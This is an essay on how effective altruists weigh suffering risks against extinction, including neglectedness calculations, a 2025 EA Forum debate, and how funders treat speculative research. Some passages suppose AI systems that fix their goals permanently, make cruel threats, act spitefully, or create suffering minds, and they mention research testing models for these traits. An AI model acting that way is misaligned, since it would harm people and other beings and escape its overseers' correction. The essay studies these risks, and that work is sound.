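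In the comments on West's essay, Brian Tomasik wrote that he expects the values that shape the long-run future to be quite alien to human ones. West replied that alien futures should average out to near zero in value, so any chance of a future with human-like values would make the expected value positive. Tomasik answered in 2019 that there was perhaps more than an 80% chance of a very alien future and that such a future was as likely to be bad as good, so the chance of a bad future was at least 40%. He accepted that the expected value could still plausibly be positive by the values of many people on the forum, but he thought that by his own values almost any future in which anyone colonises space would probably be bad.

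Tomasik and West disagreed somewhat about what will happen, but Tomasik's last remark shows that settling those questions would not have ended their disagreement. He was willing to accept much of West's conclusion for people who share West's values.

### How much depends on putting suffering first

Preventing extinction would save everyone alive and make many future lives possible, and most longtermists think those future lives account for nearly all of the value. The moral argument for prioritising s-risks is that if creating happy lives matters much less than preventing miserable ones, most of that value disappears, while s-risks remain just as bad.

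In the September 2019 version of EAF's guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues acknowledged that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected the long-term future to be very positive. They wrote that the best case for focusing on s-risks therefore came from "fairly strong normative assumptions" or from neglectedness. If so, these researchers were not much more pessimistic than other longtermists, but they gave more moral weight to what would go wrong.

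This is only moderately good evidence. EAF gave no survey or count, and the remark was part of its advice on balanced writing, given when it wanted fewer readers to become pessimists. Tomasik did not share the optimism. But EAF knew the very small group of people it was describing, and it would have been odd to misrepresent them in a document it was asking them to follow.

In the same version, EAF said it was developing a new definition of s-risks, focused on the outcomes with the highest expected badness. Under such a definition, a critic who objected that an s-risk was improbable would have to show that it was improbable relative to how bad it would be.

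People who do not think suffering matters more than happiness may still give extra weight to the worst outcomes because they dislike risk. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is 80, which looks excellent. But someone who would refuse a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of ruin in their own life might not consider this one excellent, and would give up more to remove the bad 10% than expected value alone would justify.

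People who weigh happiness and suffering equally, and don't mind risk, also have a reason to care about s-risks. If a given amount of resources can produce as much pain as pleasure, as Shulman assumed, the worst possible future is about as bad as the best is good. On a scale where extinction is zero, the best future might be worth 100 and the worst −100. Preventing an extinction that would have cut off the best future then gains 100, and replacing the worst future with the best one gains 200. These people may still reasonably put extinction first if s-risks are much less likely and not neglected enough to make up for it.

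### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is illustrative, and its only real figure is the 50 people whom 80,000 Hours counted in the s-risk field. Suppose an s-risk is 100 times less likely than extinction and equally bad, and that 10,000 people work on preventing extinction. Work on the s-risk is then 200 times more neglected. If progress is equally easy in both fields, the value of one more person working on s-risks, relative to one more working on extinction, is:

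1/100 (likelihood) × 1 (badness) × 200 (neglectedness) = 2

The s-risk comes out twice as pressing. If it is more than twice as hard to make progress on, the order reverses.

The table shows how the result changes with likelihood and badness. Each entry is how many times harder s-risk work could be than work on extinction before work on extinction became the better choice. An entry below 1 means that s-risk work would have to be easier than work on extinction to be the better choice.

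| Badness of the s-risk | 10 times less likely than extinction | 100 times less likely | 10,000 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as extinction | 20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 times as bad | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 100 times as bad | 2,000 | 200 | 2 |

If the s-risk is 100 times less likely than extinction, someone with no special concern for suffering could still choose to work on it, because the field is so small. If it is 10,000 times less likely, they would have to think it more than 50 times as bad as extinction, even if progress were equally easy. EAF named these two grounds, neglectedness and strong moral assumptions, and the likelihood determines whether neglectedness is enough on its own. 80,000 Hours says only that the likelihood is "much lower", which is consistent with either figure.

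An s-risk could be 100 times as bad as extinction because it affects more beings than would otherwise have lived, or because the evaluator gives suffering more weight. Some suffering-focused views make the ratio far higher, for example by giving no weight to the happy lives that extinction prevents, so that extinction is bad only for the people and animals who die. People with such views could accept a very low estimate of the likelihood of s-risks and still put them first, so 80,000 Hours would probably not change their minds by defending its estimate better.

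The neglectedness figure is less certain than it looks, because people who work on AI safety may reduce s-risks without meaning to. If one in ten of the 10,000 did so, 1,050 people would in effect be working on s-risks, which would make the s-risk about ten times more neglected instead of 200 times. The answer would then fall from 2 to about 0.1. The difficulty figure is the least certain, since nobody can point to an s-risk that someone has prevented.

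### The Forum's debate week

The EA Forum put a related question to its readers from 17 to 23 March 2025. *Existential Choices Debate Week* asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" than to increase "the value of futures where we survive". The second option included work on s-risks, but also work on fairer institutions, happier digital minds and anything else that might make a surviving civilisation better.

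In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Toby Tremlett (2025) invited readers to question a panel that included MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. The symposium was part of a weeklong debate that Tremlett ran and later reviewed in *All Forum events I've been involved in*. The debate drew 370 votes, 14 posts and 457 comments, 145 of them at the symposium. A debate on animal welfare and global health five months earlier had drawn 564 votes, 25 posts and 814 comments. Tremlett called the 2025 question particularly hard to pin down and thought this had made the discussion more difficult.

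*Best of*, the organisers' round-up of the week, shows the final vote as a picture but gives no average. About 80 voters' positions appear next to their public comments, and nearly two thirds of these voters disagreed with the statement. They were under a quarter of all voters, and people who explain their vote may not be typical.

The voters' reasons were very mixed. One disagreed completely because only suffering matters and extinction is not bad in itself. Another, at 64% disagreement, feared that people would treat digital minds like livestock. A third was at 71% disagreement because they put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth would die out this century at only about 1%. On the other side, a voter at 50% agreement thought that improving the future was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much less tractable. These last two voters could hold the same moral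 views and still end up on opposite sides.

One voter, at 93% disagreement, supported a pause in AI development mainly to prevent intense suffering, but preferred to campaign on the danger of extinction because they thought it more persuasive and less likely to backfire. Counts of public support for preventing extinction will therefore include a few people whose main concern is s-risks.

The definition of extinction also distorted the vote. MacAskill pointed out that the statement defined it as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and then built a lasting civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Most AI safety work therefore counted as improving futures, and someone could vote against the statement while believing that the top priority was to stop AI from killing everyone. MacAskill doubted that many people who understood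 the question would agree with the statement.

Forum user jackva objected to holding the debate at all, arguing that few interventions clearly help with only one of the two goals and that weighing extinction against other losses in public could alienate potential allies. The first point is a good reason not to treat the vote as advice on what to fund. At most, the vote suggests that many engaged readers, including people with no suffering-focused commitments, did not think survival was all that mattered. It is very little evidence of how they would rank s-risks.

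### A future that is merely disappointing

In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, released later in 2025, MacAskill argues for improving the future without relying on fear of a terrible one. He thinks that if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been, and that more is at stake in flourishing than in survival. The series covers present moral catastrophes and how easily new ones could occur, so he takes seriously some of the same precedents that s-risk researchers do. But the loss he stresses most is the good that people fail to create.

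Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, the likely one is worth 5, and there is a 1% chance of one worth −100. Replacing that 1% chance with the likely future gains about 1. Raising the likely future from 5 to 10 gains about 5, so improving the likely future, which is MacAskill's priority, comes first. Someone who counts the suffering in the terrible future ten times as heavily gains about 10 from removing the 1% chance, and would put s-risks first. In this invented example, the two sides agree on every probability and disagree only about how heavily to weigh suffering.

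At the symposium, MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, especially total extinction. He expected it to come from AI-enforced institutions or the settlement of easily defended star systems. An s-risk would often involve such a lock-in under a cruel or indifferent regime. If he is right, outsiders should worry more about bad permanent outcomes than they would if extinction were the main danger. But a lock-in could also be good or mediocre, and his estimate does not cover how often it would be terrible.

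MacAskill also defended neglectedness as a reason to work on better futures. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He did not expect anyone to spend that much, but he thought the figure showed how much demand for preventing catastrophes already exists. By contrast, hardly anyone has even a latent interest in making sure that a misaligned AI produces a somewhat better future than it otherwise would. Other participants doubted that a value meant for small safety decisions could be applied to a risk this large, but the contrast does not depend on the exact amount. It applies to s-risks at least as well as to the projects MacAskill had in mind.

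80,000 Hours, which lists s-risks among its emerging priorities, has filed two podcast interviews with MacAskill under that topic since March 2025. His arguments may bring the work more attention there, but they could also lead people to other priorities. *The case for trying to make good futures better* credits the series with dramatically changing its author's mind about what is best to do, from reducing existential risks to promoting flourishing. A reader could make the same change without ranking s-risks any higher.

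## How do evaluators treat work that has no evidence of success?

Nobody has shown that any intervention reduces s-risks, and nobody is likely to soon. The futures that researchers want to prevent could be centuries away. Each would happen once or never, so evaluators can't count cases. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody will know whether the research helped. By contrast, a charity that gives out mosquito nets can compare malaria deaths in villages that did and didn't receive them.

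Outside evaluators disagree about how to treat work that has no evidence of success. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy accept the uncertainty if enough is at stake. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, argued in 2011 that donors should heavily discount rough estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad wants to see evidence before funders commit money. Some writers on the EA Forum raise the more basic question of whether the work does good or harm.

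### Accepting the uncertainty

80,000 Hours names four beliefs as probably the most important and controversial influences on its list of problems. One is its openness to problems "where it's very uncertain what to do", or even where it is unclear that working on them has much impact. It is open to them because it cares about expected value, though it acknowledges that other people prefer problems where they can be more confident of helping. It also points out that exploration has value for a group, because if one person looks into a new problem and finds it promising, others can follow.

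This attitude should favour s-risk research, so its low rating probably comes from the scarcity of openings and doubts about how likely s-risks are, not from the lack of proven interventions.

Open Philanthropy's approach is "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures in exchange for a few enormous successes. In 2016 it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy, rates a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths as highly as one that is certain to prevent 500. It argues that ideas with strong evidence and broad appeal probably have funding already, so a donor who insists on evidence will miss most neglected work.

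Coefficient Giving wants clear goals and outputs that it can assess, and it does not fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It looks for people with good records, and its staff forecast the results of grants and check the forecasts later. It also asks how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided.

S-risk research can meet some of these conditions. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) experiments on spiteful AI models, a clear answer either way would count as success. The condition about damage is harder to meet. A hits-based funder can tolerate a 95% chance of no effect more easily than a 5% chance of serious harm. Damage was also Open Philanthropy's stated worry in 2019.

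Hits-based giving also works better when funders can see which grants succeeded, because they can then give more money to the people responsible. Coefficient Giving's own examples of success include early support for David Baker's protein design laboratory, which helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024, and campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. It can also see failures, such as gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved any lives. Funders of s-risk research may never learn which grants were good.

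### Discounting rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky imagined that he could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also made a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If he chose the action with the higher estimated value, he would let the child drown. He thought this was a mistake because it treats a wild guess as if it were as reliable as seeing a child in the water.

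He proposed combining each estimate with a "prior", meaning what one would expect before seeing it. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, did something similar by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets about 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because its score rests on more evidence.

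For charities, Karnofsky assumed that both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it simplifies to:

adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

The error here is the standard deviation of the mistakes that one expects in the estimate.

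| Estimated value | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Discounting estimates for unreliability takes away nearly all the value of an enormous, unreliable estimate but little of the value of a modest, reliable one. When the error is as large as the estimate, a larger estimate has a smaller value after the discount. This is a serious problem for s-risk research because its supporters rely so much on the size of the catastrophe.

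Milder discounts give very different answers. Someone who thought the estimate of 1,000 had a 99.99% chance of being worthless would still value it at 0.1, a hundred times more than Karnofsky's formula does. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated arguments support, because their errors partly cancel out. But it would take about 1,600 independent estimates of 1,000, each with an error of 1,000, to reach 1.6, the adjusted value of a single modest estimate. There are far fewer arguments for prioritising s-risks, and many of them share assumptions about AI and digital minds.

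A second reason for caution is the "optimizer's curse". If ten projects are all really worth 1, and an evaluator's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking project will seem worth about 2.5 on average. Likewise, when people search for the world's biggest problem, the one that looks biggest may just be the one they have overestimated most. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds the same pattern in informal choices between charities, made without calculations, but criticises Karnofsky's way of correcting for it.

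The correction depends heavily on the prior, and Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't usefully say what the prior for charities should be. He preferred to rely on intuition, which he thought drew on more information than he could put into a formula. The drawback is that outsiders can check a formula more easily than an intuition.

Toby Ord raised a more technical objection in the comments. He agreed that rough estimates need adjusting but disputed that a bell curve is always the right prior. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, projects worth 1,000 are so rare that almost no evidence could persuade an evaluator that they had found one. Suppose instead that one project in a thousand is worth 1,000 and the others are worth nothing. Evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up for a valuable project as for a worthless one then raises the chance that the project is valuable to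 about 1%, and its expected value to about 10. That expected value is 10,000 times what the bell curve gives.

The dispute is therefore largely about how common enormous successes are. Hits-based funders point to the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, but they chose those examples for their success. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a post on the EA Forum, proposed a study to measure the success rate. Even a good study would provide little evidence about s-risk research, where nobody can identify the hits.

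Karnofsky moved towards taking more risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the general properties of promising ideas as one of those issues. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, but the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept part of his earlier caution. It suspects that its models and intuitions are optimistic more often than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants.

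Amodei thought many readers had misunderstood Karnofsky's original argument. He believed Karnofsky accepted expected value as a goal but thought that writing down probabilities and payoffs was usually a bad way to pursue it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* makes the related point that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. For example, a bet on a fair coin and a bet on an untested theory may both have a 50% chance of paying off, but it is reasonable to be warier of the bet on the theory. The same wariness applies to nearly every s-risk estimate, because these estimates also rest on untested theories.

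Karnofsky also worried that if donors give to whichever charity claims the highest expected value, charities have no incentive to publish details that might lower the estimate. CLR's caution about publishing may well be sensible, but a donor who follows Karnofsky would still trust its claims less.

### Thorstad's demand for evidence

Thorstad teaches at Vanderbilt University and spent three years at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where half his job was to work on longtermism. In Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview, he explains that any forecast is shaped by the truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. The harder the subject is to predict, the more the noise and bias outweigh the truth. He thinks forecasts about the far future are almost entirely noise, so a rational listener would nearly ignore them. He refuses to make some forecasts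 because he expects people to take them too seriously.

Thorstad's hosts replied that some wild predictions come true. Few people in 1750 would have believed that anyone would walk on the Moon, so perhaps it is worth searching many implausible claims for the rare one that matters. Thorstad answered that a search is only useful if the searcher can recognize that claim, and he doubts that effective altruists can. He added that they could instead fund charities that demonstrably save lives. He compared longtermist funders to a foundation that locked its granary during the Great Depression to save money for future people. Such a foundation would probably not have prevented the Second World War, and given what many rich Americans believed at the time, it might well have funded eugenics.

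This is a better argument against guessing than against research, since research is partly how people learn to recognise needles. The example of eugenics is still useful because wealthy people who thought they were improving the future could have done great harm, and they would have had no results from which to learn this.

Thorstad also wants the debate to take place in academic journals, where experts check arguments before anyone acts on them. Most writing on s-risks falls short of this standard because it has appeared on the field's own websites or the EA Forum. But the absence of these ideas from journals may not show that they are wrong, because journals have turned away criticism too. Two journals rejected Thorstad's own paper criticising arguments that AI systems will seek power, and one editor worried that publishing a takedown might lend the arguments legitimacy.

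Thorstad admits that the disagreement comes down to priors. When he calls a claim extraordinary, he means that he finds it implausible, and he often reaches a point where neither side has more reasons to give. Effective altruists sometimes reply that even a 1% chance of an astronomically important future would justify the work. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that 1% sounds modest but is an enormous probability for a claim that nobody has supported.

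An unlikely possibility can dominate an expected value calculation if the stakes are high enough, so Thorstad cannot dismiss it just by showing that the evidence is inconclusive. But some skepticism is reasonable, because people tend to choose round probabilities such as 1% without asking whether one in a million would fit the evidence equally well.

### What research could be worth

Research may be a good use of money even if nobody yet knows of an intervention that works, because it may lead to better decisions later. Economists call this benefit the "value of information". For example, a study that costs one unit and has a 5% chance of finding something worth 50 units returns 2.5 units on average. It would break even if the chance were 2%.

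A study can be worthwhile even when acting immediately would be a mistake. Suppose a proposed intervention has a 5% chance of doing 50 units of good and a 95% chance of doing three units of harm. Its expected value is −0.35 units, so a sensible donor would reject it. But if a study costing one unit could reveal which outcome would occur, the donor would fund the intervention only when it was beneficial. The expected gain would be 2.5 units minus the cost of the study, or 1.5 units. This supports 80,000 Hours' advice to do research first.

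This result looks much better than Karnofsky's 0.001, mainly because the assumptions are different.

- **Reliable inputs.** The calculation treats the 5% and the 50 as known. If the true chance is 0.5%, the study returns 0.25 units and loses money. Karnofsky's formula exists to correct guesses of this kind.
- **Modest claims.** A finding worth 50 times the cost of the study is a large claim, but it is less extreme than an estimate of 1,000 with an equally large error.
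- **Limited losses.** A failed study costs only one unit. That is true only if the study itself does no harm and nobody acts on a false result.
- **Recognisable findings.** Researchers must be able to tell when they have found something, which is what Thorstad doubts.

The last two assumptions matter most for s-risk research. Suppose a funder pays one unit each for 100 studies, five of which could lead to something valuable. The researchers recognise four of those five, but also mistake ten worthless results for good ones. The four real findings are together worth 200 units. If acting on the false findings does no harm, the funder doubles its money. If acting on each false finding does ten units of harm, the funder breaks even, and any more harm makes the programme a loss.

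Karnofsky's discount can also apply to research. Suppose the first study's net gain of 1.5 units has an error of 1.5, and the prior is the same as before. Its adjusted value is about 0.46, far below the 1.6 of the well-supported option in the table. With a prior of zero, the formula never turns a positive estimate negative, but it makes a rough estimate less attractive than better-supported ones. A donor who could fund a strong health charity may reasonably do that, while someone whose other options are all equally speculative may reasonably choose the research.

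### Not knowing the direction

Low odds of success are less of a problem if the work can only help or do nothing. In a 2021 EA Forum post, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, Michael St Jules questioned whether AI safety work meets that condition. He suggested thinking of AI futures as a continuum, in which the AI may represent more or fewer human values. Safety work makes it more likely that the AI will represent more of them. St Jules was not sure this would reduce s-risks, because it could also mean more interest in creating sentient beings and more conflict with other powers.

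An AI that cares only about producing steel might have little use for minds that can suffer, while one that has learned almost all of what people value might fill the galaxy with conscious beings and get one crucial detail of their lives wrong. Replying to St Jules, a commenter called steve2152 conceded that the outcome furthest from human values might be less bad for s-risks than one in between. He still preferred the best outcome to the middle one, both for preventing extinction and for preventing s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly thinks that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, and it lists research on reducing "near misses" among the more robust ways to help.

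Higher stakes make a small chance of success more valuable, but they don't help when it is unclear whether an action will do more good than harm. Suppose an action has a 50.5% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49.5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Its expected value is +10. If the chances are reversed, it is −10. Nobody can estimate the chance that AI research will have good effects a century from now to within one percentage point, and multiplying the stakes by a million would only multiply both expected values by a million.

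Karnofsky's discount is closely related to sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether an action does more good than harm. After the adjustment, the estimate of 1,000 has an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the action is almost as likely to do harm as good. The action with the modest estimate of 2 still has well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. These results depend on Karnofsky's assumption that an average action has a value of zero, but they show that a weak enough estimate can leave someone with hardly any idea whether an action would do good or harm.

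People who accept this uncertainty can hedge. Someone who funds AI alignment and fears that it might increase near misses can also fund research on near misses, which is most useful if the first grant backfires. Another person in the same thread thought the best option, even from a suffering-focused perspective, was to work towards a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully before making irreversible decisions. But a commitment to reflect might also do harm, since whoever controls the period of reflection might use it to take power.

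Sign uncertainty is the most serious of these objections to s-risk research, because higher stakes and more patience don't remove it. It is also the easiest to abuse, since people can imagine how almost anything could backfire. A critic should at least describe a plausible way the work could cause harm and give some reason to think that harm is as likely as the benefit.

### The researchers' reply, tested on one example

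The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the far future is very hard to predict, and offers two ways to deal with this. The first is to look for near-term events that could lock in a "persistent state", a condition of the world that lasts a very long time once it begins. For example, if a powerful AI system could fix its goals permanently in the next few decades, researchers would not need to predict the next million years, only to know which goals are more dangerous and how to make them less likely. The second is to leave later generations better placed to prevent s-risks, since they will know more about the dangers.

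CLR admits that both approaches have weaknesses. With the first, it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are more dangerous, or to stop the world from drifting gradually into a bad one. The second still requires knowing what would help later people reduce suffering rather than increase it. CLR suggests, as an example, a norm against actions that risk causing immense suffering.

If AI companies adopted such a norm before anyone built a system capable of locking in its goals, they might test whether their models make cruel threats or create large numbers of simulated people. Outsiders could check whether the companies had adopted the norm and were following it. Advocates would then get some evidence of progress within a few years, even though nobody can observe the final outcome.

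Adopting a norm against immense suffering may not prevent it. Most people disapprove of cruelty to animals, but factory farming grew anyway because few of them thought their disapproval applied to buying cheap chicken. Such a norm would have to cover suffering caused as a by-product and suffering in unfamiliar minds, the cases where people most easily make exceptions. The norm could also backfire, because a government that announces it will do almost anything to prevent immense suffering shows its enemies what to threaten.

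Suppose there is a 1% chance of a dangerous lock-in, and campaigning for the norm has a 30% chance of reducing this to 0.9%, a 20% chance of backfiring and raising it to 1.05%, and a 50% chance of having no effect. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. If the chance of success stays at 30%, the chance of backfiring would have to reach 60% to cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, but evaluators can at least argue about them. Historians could study how often similar norms have constrained governments, and game theorists could study whether announcing them invites threats.

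Anthony DiGiovanni, who worked on CLR's research team, doubts that the second approach solves the problem. In comments on the EA Forum, he argues that a strategy may help later people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet, but that this isn't enough if its side effects could still very plausibly outweigh that benefit. A campaign for the norm might change politics, trade and the settlement of space in ways that matter much more than the 0.02 points. He makes a similar point about donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, whose indirect effects on the far future may outweigh the lives saved.

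His objection is strong, but if it holds for malaria nets, it holds for nearly everything people do for the far future, so it isn't a reason to single out s-risk research. CLR's first approach does better on this example than its second. An advocate who tries to influence the goals of AI systems over the next few decades can look for a fairly specific effect, while one who hopes that people in 500 years will use the norm wisely has much less to check. CLR similarly suggests in its guide that targeted measures may be preferable to broad ones, as far as they avoid changing many things at once.

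### Is the standard stricter than for extinction risk?

Work to prevent human extinction, like work on suffering risks, has no outcome data. Humanity has survived so far, but nobody can show that a particular grant was the reason. Evaluators who think missing evidence is a decisive objection should therefore apply that objection to both fields.

In 2011, Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell, criticized the claim that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. He was not writing about s-risks. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert in an interview that he had looked for a detailed argument that a pandemic could wipe out humanity and had not found one. The only mammal he could name that a pandemic had driven extinct was a species of rat on a single island. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in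 six, and Thorstad's own figure, if he had to give one, would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower.

Thorstad also describes a "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers study asteroids and supervolcanoes and find that these are unlikely to kill everyone, longtermists shift their concern to dangers that are harder to study, such as future AI. Thorstad thinks each reassuring result should lower their estimate of the total risk. S-risks are even harder to study than extinction, so his argument should apply to them at least as strongly.

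Another of Thorstad's arguments affects work on both extinction and suffering risks. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has only about a 0.24% chance of surviving 27 centuries, so preventing one disaster protects a fairly short future unless the risk soon falls sharply and stays low. This also makes humanity less likely to last long enough to cause suffering across the galaxy, although an AI that outlived its makers could still do so. Longtermists dispute this. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the EA Forum for a good answer, and Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argued that Thorstad's corrections do not undermine the case for preventing extinction.

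More sympathetic evaluators don't require evidence of success from either s-risk research or work on AI-enabled power grabs. 80,000 Hours ranks power grabs near the top of its list, although that tiny field has no track record either. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a comparison of the evidence it expects from the two fields, but their decisions make it hard to argue that s-risk research ranks low because it has no track record.

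The two fields differ in how much indirect evidence they can offer. Someone who wants to prevent an extinction-level pandemic can test a vaccine or a warning system in an ordinary outbreak. S-risk researchers can run experiments on current AI models, and animal advocates have made measurable progress against factory farming, which is the best precedent for an s-risk. Coefficient Giving estimates that cage-free campaigns improve the lives of more than 250 million birds a year. This is good evidence that people can reduce suffering on a large scale when the victims are visible and companies care about their reputations, but weaker evidence that they could help digital minds that a future government might hide.

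Evaluators are probably stricter with s-risk research when they consider whether it might do harm, as Open Philanthropy's handling of the 2019 grant suggests. Extinction-risk researchers face a similar problem, because saving humanity is only good if the future is good on balance. Most longtermists are confident enough about the future that they rarely ask a biosecurity project to prove that human survival is desirable. S-risk researchers usually have to answer the equivalent question before they get funding.
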